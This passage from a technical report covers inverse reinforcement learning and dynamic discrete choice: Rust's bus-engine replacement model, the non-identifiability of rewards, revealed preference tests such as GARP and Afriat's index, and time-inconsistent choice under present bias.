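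Zurcher replaced engines across the fleet at anything from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, whereas the best rule would be to replace every engine at the same mileage if mileage were all that mattered. An analyst could add random error to that fixed rule, but Rust called this "internally inconsistent", because the analyst would derive the rule from optimal behaviour and then assume that Zurcher randomly departs from it. Rust's shocks stand for things Zurcher knew that were not in the mileage records, such as a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running smoothly, or a workshop with no free bay.

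For the newer buses, Rust estimated a replacement cost of 11.7 and a monthly running cost that rises by 0.0048 for each 5,000 miles, both in units of the shock scale. Choices alone can't show what a unit is worth in dollars, but Zurcher had supplied the actual cost of a replacement, about $9,500. That makes one unit about $810 and the rise in running costs about $3.90 a month for each 5,000 miles. (Rust's text gives $3.75, which doesn't quite match his table.) For the 1975 buses the rise was only $1.70. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although each replacement cost about 25% more.

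Rust's study gives modest evidence that Zurcher looked ahead, but it doesn't show that he looked ahead correctly. Rust compared a forward-looking version of the model, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, to a myopic version that counts only the current month. For the newer buses, he rejected the myopic version with a p-value of 0.029. For the 1975 buses, the p-value was 0.053, and Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, got 0.078 after reprocessing the raw data and finding about ten bus-months in a different mileage step. Pooling all the buses gives a much stronger rejection, but Rust's own tests count against pooling them.

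Rust also found that none of his cost functions fitted significantly worse than a free-form curve of replacement rates by mileage. This supports the model, but any rule of thumb that produced a similar curve would have passed the same test. When asked which curves best described his behaviour, Zurcher picked those that level off at 7 or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, as the curves from Rust's preferred models do. The model also assumes that one month's shocks are independent of the next month's, given the mileage. Rust found no strong evidence against this for the 1975 buses, but clear evidence against it for the newer ones, perhaps because of lasting differences between individual buses.

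### Two ways to estimate the reward

Rust first estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often buses moved up by zero, one or two mileage steps in a month. He then estimated the cost parameters with the nested fixed point algorithm, which has one loop inside another. For each set of parameters, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and the softmax formula turns the solution into a probability of replacement at every mileage. The likelihood of those parameters is the product of the probabilities of Zurcher's actual choices. The outer loop adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood, and the inner loop runs again.

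The simplest inner loop puts a trial value function into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the new trial, and repeats. This always converges, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9999$, though, this only guarantees that the error halves in about 7,000 passes. Rust instead used a version of Newton's method, which solved the 90-state problem in two iterations and about a minute on an IBM PC. The number of states is the bigger obstacle. Four variables with 90 steps each would give 65.6 million states, and the inner loop has to compute a value for each one for every set of parameters.

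In 1993 Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid the repeated solutions. They noticed that the choice probabilities, which an analyst can estimate directly, already reveal a lot about the Q-values. Their conditional choice probability estimator works as follows when the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities $\pi(a|s)$ and the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ from the frequencies in the records.
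2. Compute the average shock behind each choice, which under the Gumbel assumption is $-\sigma \log \pi(a|s)$. An action that people take one time in a hundred wins only when its shock is unusually large, on average $4.6\sigma$. For an action they take 99 times in a hundred, the figure is $0.01\sigma$.
3. Put these averages into the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) - \sigma\log\pi(a|s) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big]$$

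4. Solve this linear system once for each feature and once for the shocks. Then choose the feature weights that make the recorded choices most likely under the softmax formula.

The equation contains no maximum because the method assumes that the demonstrator's policy already solves the problem in Rust's inner loop, so there is no need to compute the solution. The same assumption lets a backup use the demonstrator's next action if it adds $-\log \pi$, because under this model an unlikely action is evidence of a large hidden payoff. If the action was a mistake, this correction adds a payoff that never existed, and the added payoff is larger for rarer mistakes.

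The saving makes the estimated weights less accurate, since errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry through to them. According to Rawat and Rust, Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this problem in 2002 by computing new choice probabilities from the estimated weights and repeating the procedure. If the repetitions converge, they give the same estimate as the nested method when both maximise the likelihood of the choices alone. Both methods still need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when a state has many variables.

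### The same formula from entropy

Machine-learning researchers derived these equations differently. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) looked for a policy that matches the demonstrator's average feature totals. Many policies do, so they chose the one with the highest causal entropy, a measure of how random the actions are given what has happened so far, to avoid assuming more structure than the data require. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching conditions, and the resulting policy follows the softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation.

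One can also describe this policy as the choice of a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In a single state, with $\sigma = 1$, such a person chooses probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

$$\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, $Q(s,a) - \log q_a$ is the same for every action, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Substituting this back gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, exactly as in the shock model. Kang proves that the two models imply the same Q-values, the same policy and the same distribution of records if their scales match and the shocks have mean zero. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish them.

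The randomness can therefore be interpreted in at least three ways. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, but they mention work by Matějka and McKay in which the entropy term represents the cost of gathering information before a single choice. Ramachandran and Amir treated the randomness as error.

The same records fit all three interpretations, but the choice between them matters once someone wants to act on the estimates. Suppose a city is deciding whether to close the lake road, which the commuter uses one morning in four. The average values are −24 for the motorway and −30 for the lake road, and $\sigma$ is about 5.5 minutes. If the detours are mistakes, the commuter now averages −25.5, and closing the road would save 1.5 minutes a day. If they are responses to hidden payoffs, the soft value of having both roads is −22.4, and closing the lake road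 would leave the commuter worse off by the equivalent of 1.6 minutes a day. The entropy interpretation also gives −22.4, but only because it counts the satisfaction of being unpredictable as worth about three minutes.

If a program took over Zurcher's job and maximised Rust's estimated reward using only mileage, it would replace every engine at the same mileage. It would do better than Zurcher if the variation in his decisions came from error, but worse if he was responding to failed parts and full workshops.

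The two models can also lead to different inferences about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir put ordinary Q-values, computed with a hard maximum, into the softmax formula, so a person in their model makes errors now but values the future as if the errors will stop. In the shock model, the person expects future shocks and benefits from them, so a state with ten equally good actions is worth $2.3\sigma$ more than a state with only one of them. If someone keeps heading for places with many options, the options alone can explain this under the shock model, but only a higher reward can explain it under the error model.

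### Rewards that fit equally well

Even an analyst who is right about the shocks can't recover the reward from behaviour alone. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

so the records reveal only the differences between Q-values in the same state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions there are $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent differences and $|S||A|$ unknown rewards. That leaves one unknown too many in every state, even if the analyst knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities.

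One reward always fits perfectly, namely the logarithm of the choice probability, $\hat r(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s)$. The proof takes three lines (with $\sigma = 1$):

1. Try $V(s) = 0$ in every state, which makes $Q(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s)$.
2. Then $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = \log\sum_a\pi(a|s) = \log 1 = 0$, so $V = 0$ solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.
3. The softmax formula gives $e^{\log\pi(a|s)}/1 = \pi(a|s)$, the policy in the records.

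The proof works whether the person is an expert, a beginner or choosing at random, and for any discount factor and any transition probabilities. It doesn't cover a rule that never takes some action, because zero has no logarithm, but it does cover a nearly identical rule that takes that action one time in a million. Under the shock model, as under strict optimality, any behavioural rule is therefore at least nearly optimal for some problem, so a good fit alone is no evidence for the model.

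The other rewards that fit come from potential-based shaping. Pick any number $h(s)$ for each state and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)h(s') - h(s)$$

At each step, shaping subtracts $h$ of the present state from the reward and adds the discounted, expected $h$ of the next state. Each subtraction cancels the previous addition, so the expected total changes by $-h$ of the starting state whatever the person does. Every Q-value in a state falls by the same amount, so the choices stay the same. Kang recounts that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, for dynamic discrete choice, that shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity when the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, and that Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for entropy models in 2021. The log-probability reward is the case where $h$ equals the soft value $V$.

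These rewards agree about behaviour only while the transition probabilities stay the same. In the two-step problem, suppose that waiting in state A no longer leads to B but ends the run. To predict how often the person will now wait, one needs to know how much stopping pays compared with waiting, apart from anything that B offers. The answer depends on what the analyst assumed about the payoffs in B. With $\sigma = 1$, each row below reproduces the 100 recorded runs exactly:

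| Assumption about B | Inferred reward for stopping minus waiting | Predicted share who wait after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pays 3 (the truth) | 3.28 | 4% |
| Taking pays 0 | 0.58 | 36% |
| Skipping pays 0 | −0.04 | 51% |
| Log-probability reward | −0.41 | 60% |

The true difference is 1. Even the row that starts from the true payoff of taking gives the wrong difference, because the demonstrator doesn't choose the way the model assumes.

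Rust's data show the same weakness in the discount factor. With linear running costs and all the buses pooled, the forward-looking model fits better than the myopic one by 6.4 units of log-likelihood. With a cubic cost function, the myopic model fits better by 0.1. When costs can be any function of mileage, the two fit identically. Yet the myopic model predicts a much stronger response to a change in engine prices. Past behaviour couldn't show which prediction was right, because the price had hardly changed. Rust rejected the myopic model partly because of the costs it implies. By his estimates for the 1975 buses, monthly running costs rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles in the myopic model, against $1.70 in the forward-looking one.

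### What pins the reward down

The usual remedy in econometrics is to assume that the payoff of one action is known in each state. Call this the anchor action $a_s$ and suppose that it pays 0. The softmax formula and the soft Bellman equation then combine, with $\sigma = 1$, into

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_s|s) + \beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a_s)V(s')$$

where everything except $V$ is known. Solving this linear system gives the values, the log-odds then give every Q-value, and subtracting the discounted future value from each Q-value leaves the reward.

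Kang calls the anchor a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about the fit, since the model can reproduce the recorded choices with any anchor. But Rawat and Rust are right to worry about predictions, because the table above shows that setting the payoff of taking to zero gives different forecasts from setting the payoff of skipping to zero. The choice of anchor therefore needs a justification. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serialised fiction and assumed that a reader who quits gets nothing more from the story. That assumption is easier to defend than a guess about how much a reader enjoys a particular chapter.

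Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that knowing the mean reward of some reference policy in each state can replace knowing the payoff of a single action. An analyst could estimate this mean from a separate dataset that records rewards, which is better than assuming it.

Anchors don't help if the analyst wrongly assumes rational expectations. The analyst would still conclude that the commuter who overestimates jams on the bridge likes the lake. If the analyst knows the reward, the same equations can recover the person's beliefs instead, as researchers have done for tennis players who want to win the game. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating transition probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still implicitly assume rational expectations.

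Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and shaping from the data. In 2018, Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's and builds the shaping formula into the classifier. In their best-known test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy from an earlier imitation method failed completely, while the learned reward let the robot develop a new gait. But Kang shows that the method's guarantee holds only if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. Economic problems usually violate the first condition because the reward depends on the action, as when replacing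 an engine costs money that keeping it doesn't.

Watching the same person in more than one environment is more convincing. In the two-step problem, a few runs in which waiting ends the game would show directly how much the person values stopping over waiting. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities differ enough. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors. Rawat and Rust, citing Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), note that with finite data, two environments that satisfy the mathematical condition but differ only slightly can still leave large errors in the inferred reward.

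### Predictions that don't need the reward

Some questions can be answered without identifying the reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. This is because shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the amount cancels when two policies are compared. The log-probability reward is therefore good enough for such comparisons, although it does not measure what the person likes. It also correctly predicts how the person would choose if an option disappeared and nothing else changed.

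In the two-step problem, all four rewards in the table make stopping at A worth 0.58 more than waiting and then taking. The true values are 1 for stopping and 2.7 for waiting and then taking. The comparison is the same whatever the anchor, but it is wrong here because the demonstrator doesn't choose as the model assumes.

The theorem generally does not cover changes to the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Widening a bridge or switching off a robot's legs is such a change, so predicting behaviour after it requires an anchor or data from a second environment. Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) concluded that, in dynamic discrete choice, predictions of behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the identifying assumptions, but important classes of predictions are not.

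### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent researchers have mostly tried to make these models usable with many state variables and flexible rewards. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) replaced the linear systems of Hotz and Miller with backups on recorded transitions, so the analyst no longer has to estimate transition probabilities. Kang warns that the version with linear approximation can diverge when the recorded mix of states doesn't match the policy being evaluated. In his two-state example, the true value is zero in both states, but the estimate grows exponentially.

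A related problem affects any method that minimises the squared error of a backup. The records contain only one next state for each action, so the squared error includes the variance across the possible next states. On the motorway, the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes on four days in five and 30 minutes on the fifth. This variation alone adds an average squared error of 64, even when the estimated values are exactly right. A learner can reduce the error by estimating values for the two outcomes that are too close together, and more data doesn't prevent this. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain correct for the problem by training a second neural network to estimate the expected next value, then subtracting the variance. Their method still relies on an anchor action, and its convergence guarantee requires networks that can represent the true functions.

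Oğuz and Bray (2026) reduce computation by rewriting the Bellman equation to eliminate the inner loop. According to Rawat and Rust, Oğuz and Bray report estimation up to three orders of magnitude faster and allow the reward to be modelled with a neural network.

Flexible machine-learning estimates of a reward usually come without valid confidence intervals, while the classical econometric intervals rely on a simple parametric reward. Van der Laan and colleagues address this by estimating the choice probabilities with any suitable learning method, using their logarithms as the reward, and adding a correction that removes the leading bias from the first-stage estimates. Under their conditions, this gives valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the gain from switching policies. One condition is that every action has a probability safely above zero in every state, which often fails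 for skilled demonstrators. The intervals also measure only sampling error. In the two-step problem, they would narrow around 0.58 as the records accumulated and soon exclude the true difference of −1.7 by a wide margin.

Rawat and Rust themselves have doubts about the premise that people choose optimally. They note that a chess program's ability to beat every human is evidence that people are not perfect optimisers, and that few researchers have adapted these models to imperfect ones. The strongest support they cite comes from experiments that changed people's circumstances. Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues each fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how a treatment group's behaviour would change. Such a test can reveal errors that a good fit to past choices would not, but it supports the model only for changes like the one in the experiment.

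## Revealed preference and dynamic choice

A good fit to the shock model does not show that a person is maximising anything. Economists have an older test that assumes nothing about shocks. They observe one person's choices from several sets of options and check whether a single fixed ranking could have produced them all.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases, because nobody can observe utility. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the bundle they bought. Economists call this way of inferring preferences revealed preference. Ng and Russell's inequalities rely on the same inference, with recorded actions in place of purchases.

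### When choices fit one ranking

Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a person buys 2 apples and 4 pears. A week later apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and the same person buys 4 apples and 2 pears. They spend 10 each time. But the second week's bundle would have cost only 8 in the first week (4 × 1 + 2 × 2), and the first week's bundle would have cost only 8 in the second (2 × 2 + 4 × 1). Each week the person could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left over for more fruit, so no fixed ranking that favours more fruit over less can explain both purchases.

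Preferences can also contradict each other in longer cycles, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives the exact condition that excludes such cycles. Let $x_k$ be the bundle that the person bought at prices $p_k$. The purchase reveals a preference for $x_k$ over every bundle $y$ that cost no more at those prices ($p_k \cdot y \le p_k \cdot x_k$), and a strict preference if $y$ cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x_1$ to $x_m$, the purchase of $x_m$ does not reveal a strict preference for $x_m$ over $x_1$.

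In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that utility maximisation implies this axiom and nothing more for data of this kind. As Echenique states the theorem, these four claims are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

1. The purchases maximise some utility function for which a better bundle always exists nearby.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers $V_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that $V_j \le V_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_j - x_k)$ for every pair of purchases.
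4. The purchases maximise a utility function that is increasing and concave.

Here $V_k$ acts as the utility of a bundle and $\lambda_k$ as the utility of an extra unit of money. For the fruit, the inequalities become $V_2 \le V_1 - 2\lambda_1$ and $V_1 \le V_2 - 2\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible. When suitable numbers do exist, they directly provide a utility function that explains the purchases:

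$$U(x) = \min_k \big[V_k + \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x - x_k)\big]$$

The inequalities guarantee that $U(x_k) = V_k$. Any other bundle the person could afford at prices $p_k$ has $p_k \cdot (x - x_k) \le 0$, so its utility is at most $V_k$.

The first claim excludes a person who is indifferent to everything, the same case as a reward of zero, which made every policy optimal. Once that case is excluded and prices vary enough, the data can refute the claim that a person maximises something stable. The test is still easy to pass, because a single purchase never violates GARP, and neither does any number of purchases at the same prices with different incomes. Demonstrations from one environment are like a single purchase, since they show only one policy of those available to the person. That is why a second environment was so useful for identifying rewards.

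### Afriat's efficiency index

GARP only classifies a person's choices as consistent or inconsistent, and a trivial slip is enough to fail. Afriat therefore proposed a measure in 1972 of how close a person's choices come to being consistent, which economists now call the critical cost efficiency index. The calculation multiplies every budget by a fraction $e$ and treats a bundle as a rejected alternative only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear.

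With $e = 0.9$, the fruit buyer's budget shrinks to 9 each week. The other bundle costs 8, so the contradiction remains. With $e = 0.8$, the budget is 8 and the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper, so the purchases pass. The index is 0.8. For a contradiction between two purchases, *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) describes the same calculation as finding the smaller of two budget cuts, either of which would remove the contradiction. Here both cuts are 20%.

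An index of 0.8 means that a stable ranking can explain the purchases if we allow the person to waste up to a fifth of each budget. The person could lose this money to a trader who buys each bundle in the week when it costs 8 and sells it to them for 10 in the other week. But the index doesn't explain why the choices are inconsistent. This person bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, perhaps because they took a high price as a sign of quality. The records could also come from a couple who take turns shopping and like different fruit.

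A person can also make a mistake and still get a perfect score. Suppose the two goods are payouts on the toss of a fair coin. A payout of 1 costs 2 on heads and 1 on tails, and a person spends 10 on 4 for heads and 2 for tails. Buying 2 for heads and 4 for tails would have given the same gamble for 8, so the person wasted 2, but a single purchase always has an index of 1. Echenique and colleagues make the general point that the index misses such mistakes because it tests whether people maximise some utility function, not whether they maximise expected utility. In data from three experiments with over 1,000 subjects each, they found many people whose choices were consistent with maximising some utility function but not with maximising expected utility.

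### Plans that later choices undo

Afriat's theorem treats each purchase as a separate decision. Bellman's method deals with sequences of decisions and requires a further kind of stability. Its optimality equation uses one number, $V^*(s')$, for both the value of what the person now wants to happen after reaching $s'$ and the value of what they will actually get. These values are the same only if the person later carries out the earlier plan.

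Exponential discounting, which Samuelson introduced in 1937, guarantees this agreement. If a reward on Wednesday is worth 0.9 times as much as one on Tuesday, that ratio is the same whether the person chooses on Monday or Tuesday. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that other ways of discounting break the agreement.

The simplest example is present bias, in which a person multiplies every reward after today by an extra factor $b$ below 1. (Economists usually write $\beta$ for this factor and $\delta$ for the ordinary discount factor, but this report already uses $\beta$ for the ordinary discount factor.) *A simple framework for the axiomatization of exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2015) credits the model to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997. Suppose $b = 0.7$, there is no other discounting, and the person can choose between 5 on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday.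 On Monday both rewards are in the future, so they are worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, and the person plans to wait for the 6. On Tuesday the 5 is worth its full value while the 6 is still worth 4.2, so the person takes the 5.

No single exponential discount factor fits both preferences. Preferring the 6 on Monday requires $6\beta^2 > 5\beta$, so $\beta$ must be above 5/6. Preferring the 5 on Tuesday requires $5 > 6\beta$, so $\beta$ must be below 5/6.

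The same kind of reversal can be constructed for any discounting rule whose day-to-day ratio changes, by choosing two rewards whose ratio lies between two of the rule's daily ratios. In this example, a one-day delay multiplies value by 0.7 if it starts today and by 1 if it starts tomorrow, and the ratio of the rewards is 5/6. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state the general result, which they credit partly to Strotz, that only exponential discounting never reverses a preference as time passes. The hyperbolic rule, common in psychology, gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, so it can reverse preferences.

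However, a reversal doesn't prove that someone is present-biased. The 5 may be worth more on Tuesday than the person expected. The discount factor may also vary at random from day to day, which is how *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) explains the same sort of reversal. Or the person may think that any promised reward has a 70% chance of arriving, and that they will find out only on the day. If they must make a binding choice on Monday, they should pick the 6, since both rewards are equally doubtful. On Tuesday, with the 5 in their hand and the 6 still only a promise, they should take the 5. Bellman's method fits this person's behaviour, because they maximise expected reward at every step.

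### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Skalse and Abate use a gym example to illustrate three of the ways people can respond when their preferences do change. Joining gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after that. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats staying at home. But for someone who has just joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

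A naive chooser doesn't foresee this change, so they join the gym and never exercise. A sophisticated chooser predicts that they won't exercise, so they don't pay for a membership. A resolute chooser joins and then exercises because they planned to.

The sophisticated chooser needs two values where Bellman's method needs one. In the notation of this section, the model that Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use becomes, without payoff shocks,

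$$w(s,a) = r(s,a) + b\beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

$$v(s) = r(s,a^*) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a^*)\, v(s')$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest $w$ in state $s$. The person picks actions by $w$, which includes the bias, while $v$ is the long-run value of what they will really do. The equation for $v$ is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy. What has gone is the maximum over $v$ itself. Abbring and colleagues prove that the version with shocks always has a solution over an infinite horizon, but it may have several, so the same preferences can be compatible with more than one pattern of behaviour.

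If the person only chooses on Tuesday, the naive and sophisticated choosers both take the 5, and the resolute chooser waits for the 6. An observer who sees one such trajectory ending in the 5 cannot tell whether the person is naive, sophisticated or an impatient exponential discounter. If the person can also pay 0.5 on Monday to remove the option of taking the 5, the sophisticated chooser pays, because 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7 is more than the 3.5 they would otherwise get. The naive and resolute choosers see no reason to pay, because they expect to wait anyway.

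| Chooser | Pays to remove the 5? | Ends up with | Exponential discounter with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | 5 on Tuesday | Any with a discount factor below 5/6 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | 6 on Wednesday | None |
| Resolute | No | 6 on Wednesday | Any with a discount factor above 5/6 |

If the observer knows the rewards, only the sophisticated chooser leaves distinctive evidence here. In the gym example, only the naive chooser does, because no exponential discounter would pay for a membership and go straight home. If the rewards are unknown, even this evidence is open to doubt, since some people might enjoy owning a membership.

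The underlying difficulty is that a plan the person abandons never appears in their behaviour, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*. One response is to test whether a single record of spending satisfies the equations that a sophisticated consumer's choices should satisfy. They show that this test is too lenient, because for some patterns of prices every possible record of spending passes.

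Observing choices from several sets of options allows a sharper test. Echenique and Tserenjigmid derive exact conditions for each type, which two diners can illustrate. The first diner chooses between two cafés that both serve soup, and each day one of them also has cake. The diner always goes to the café without cake and has soup. Ties aside, a consistent or naive person would not do this, because their ranking of the two cafés' soups would have to change from day to day. A sophisticated person would, to avoid eating the cake. The second diner chooses between two cafés that both serve chips, one of which also has salad, and always goes where there is salad but orders chips. A naive person who keeps planning to eat salad would do this, but a sophisticated person would not.

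The first diner is better evidence of changing preferences than the second. Under the shock model, a consistent person might also prefer the café with salad for the extra option, but would have no reason to keep avoiding an option.

### Recovering the discounting from data

An econometrician who suspects present bias might try to estimate $b$ and $\beta$ along with the rewards. Abbring and colleagues prove that choices alone are not enough to do this, because even with an anchor action, for any values of $b$ and $\beta$ there is a set of rewards that fits the behaviour exactly.

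The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, which requires two situations where an action has the same immediate value but leads to different futures. If people choose differently in the two situations, the cause must be how much they care about the future. Abbring and colleagues apply this to margarine purchases. A rival brand's price doesn't change how much a household likes the brand it is buying, but it helps predict future prices, which matter to a household that knows it tends to stick with whatever it bought last.

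Two periods of data can identify only the product $b\beta$, the weight on the next period. A third period helps distinguish $b$ from $\beta$ because its weight is $b\beta^2$. For example, a person with $b = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$ gives the next two days weights of 0.7 and 0.7, whereas an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.7 gives them 0.7 and 0.49. But $b$ and $\beta$ have nearly the same effect in the equations, so real samples give a precise estimate of their product and poor estimates of each.

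With two exclusion restrictions and $J$ states, up to $J^2$ pairs of discount factors can also fit the data, each with its own rewards. The margarine model has 120 states, so the limit would be 14,400 pairs with two restrictions, but the model has 3,400 restrictions to narrow them down. An earlier analysis of the same purchases assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away counts for less than 3% of its value. Few people are that impatient, so the estimate more plausibly reflects how little people plan when buying margarine.

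Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for preference reversals more directly, for instance by studying people who restrict their own future options. Their method also assumes that people are sophisticated, meaning that they foresee their own preference reversals, as does *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021).

In a 2015 study of decisions about mammograms, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang argued that almost every dataset their model could generate would determine both the rewards and the person's degree of naivety. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this claim is empty. "Almost every" allows for exceptions in a set of measure zero, and all the datasets the model can produce lie in that set. They give a simple parallel in which three measurements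 each equal $a_1 + a_2$. There are more equations than unknowns, but only the sum can be determined.

A related problem in inverse reinforcement learning is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts. Suppose a noisily rational person with $b = 0.7$ repeatedly chooses between 5 now and 6 tomorrow. With a noise scale of 1, the log-odds of taking the 5 are 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8, so they take it 69% of the time. Rewards of 0.8 now and 0 tomorrow give the same log-odds. Yet someone maximising the undiscounted sum of rewards should wait in the first case and take the immediate reward in the second.

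Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in almost any problem that is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, if the person discounts the next step differently from the exponential rule the observer wants to apply. For any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under the observer's rule. Besides present bias, the theorem covers exponential discounters whose discount factor the observer changes. The observer can leave a consistent person's discount factor alone, but a consistent plan for an inconsistent person requires changing the discounting, and the records don't contain enough information to do that. An independent measurement of one of the rewards would help, as it did with the anchor action.

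### Whether reason requires consistency

An observer could treat every reversal of a plan as an error if rationality requires people to carry out their plans, but otherwise some reversals may be part of choosing well. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about this requirement in connection with risk, where similar reversals occur.

Many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This combination violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of chances is the first pair divided by four. In a two-stage version, a draw eliminates three in four entrants, and each survivor chooses between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Before the draw, people with these preferences plan to gamble, since that gives them a 20% chance of 4,000 rather than a 25% chance of 3,000, but if they survive it they want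 the sure 3,000.

Hammond (1988) argued in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* that a rational person could not have these preferences. His argument applies to the draw as follows.

1. At any later point, a person should choose as they would if the remaining decisions were the whole problem. The survivor should therefore take the sure 3,000.
2. Only the consequences matter, not the order in which decisions and chance events occur. Choosing after the draw leads to the same chances as choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 in one step.
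3. The person should therefore prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 in the one-step choice, but they don't.

Hammond generalised this into a theorem. Anyone who satisfies both conditions, and whose choices don't jump when probabilities change slightly, must maximise expected utility.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected the first step, arguing that a person who cares about a gamble as a whole doesn't have to ignore the risks they have already run. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but prefers to toss a coin because that is fair. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she should toss again. The mother can reasonably refuse because he has already had his chance. The survivor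 of the draw can likewise count the risk they ran as part of the gamble and stick to the plan.

Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended resolute choice on practical grounds. In the example with the 5 and the 6, the resolute chooser gets the 6 without giving anything up, while the sophisticated chooser gives up 0.5 to get it. Both face a wait for the 6 on Tuesday, so the resolute chooser is better off by Monday's standard and no worse off by Tuesday's. One objection is that the person prefers the 5 on Tuesday, and it's unclear why Monday's plan should outweigh that preference. If having made the plan changes what they want, the plan and the preference no longer conflict.

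People seem able to stick to plans of this kind. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, gave subjects in Rome 27 problems in which they divided 40 euros between two options. Chance picked one option, and the subjects then divided the money they had put on it between two more. The four types in the title should divide the money differently at the first or second stage, and most subjects fitted the resolute type best. A significant minority were sophisticated and few were naive. This is fairly weak evidence of resolve, because nothing in the experiment was very tempting. A rule of thumb could also account for some of the consistency, because a subject who divides the money in proportion to the chances behaves exactly like a consistent maximiser with logarithmic utility.

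Hammond's theorem shows what people must give up if they depart from expected utility, but it doesn't show that giving it up is irrational. For someone learning from demonstrations, this dispute affects what the state must include. An observer whose records omit the coin toss would conclude that the mother favours her daughter. Skalse and Abate prove that in some problems every resolute policy depends on more than the current state. A resolute person can still be maximising something, but the observer needs the history, or at least the original plan, to find out what it is.

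### Objections to reading preferences from choices

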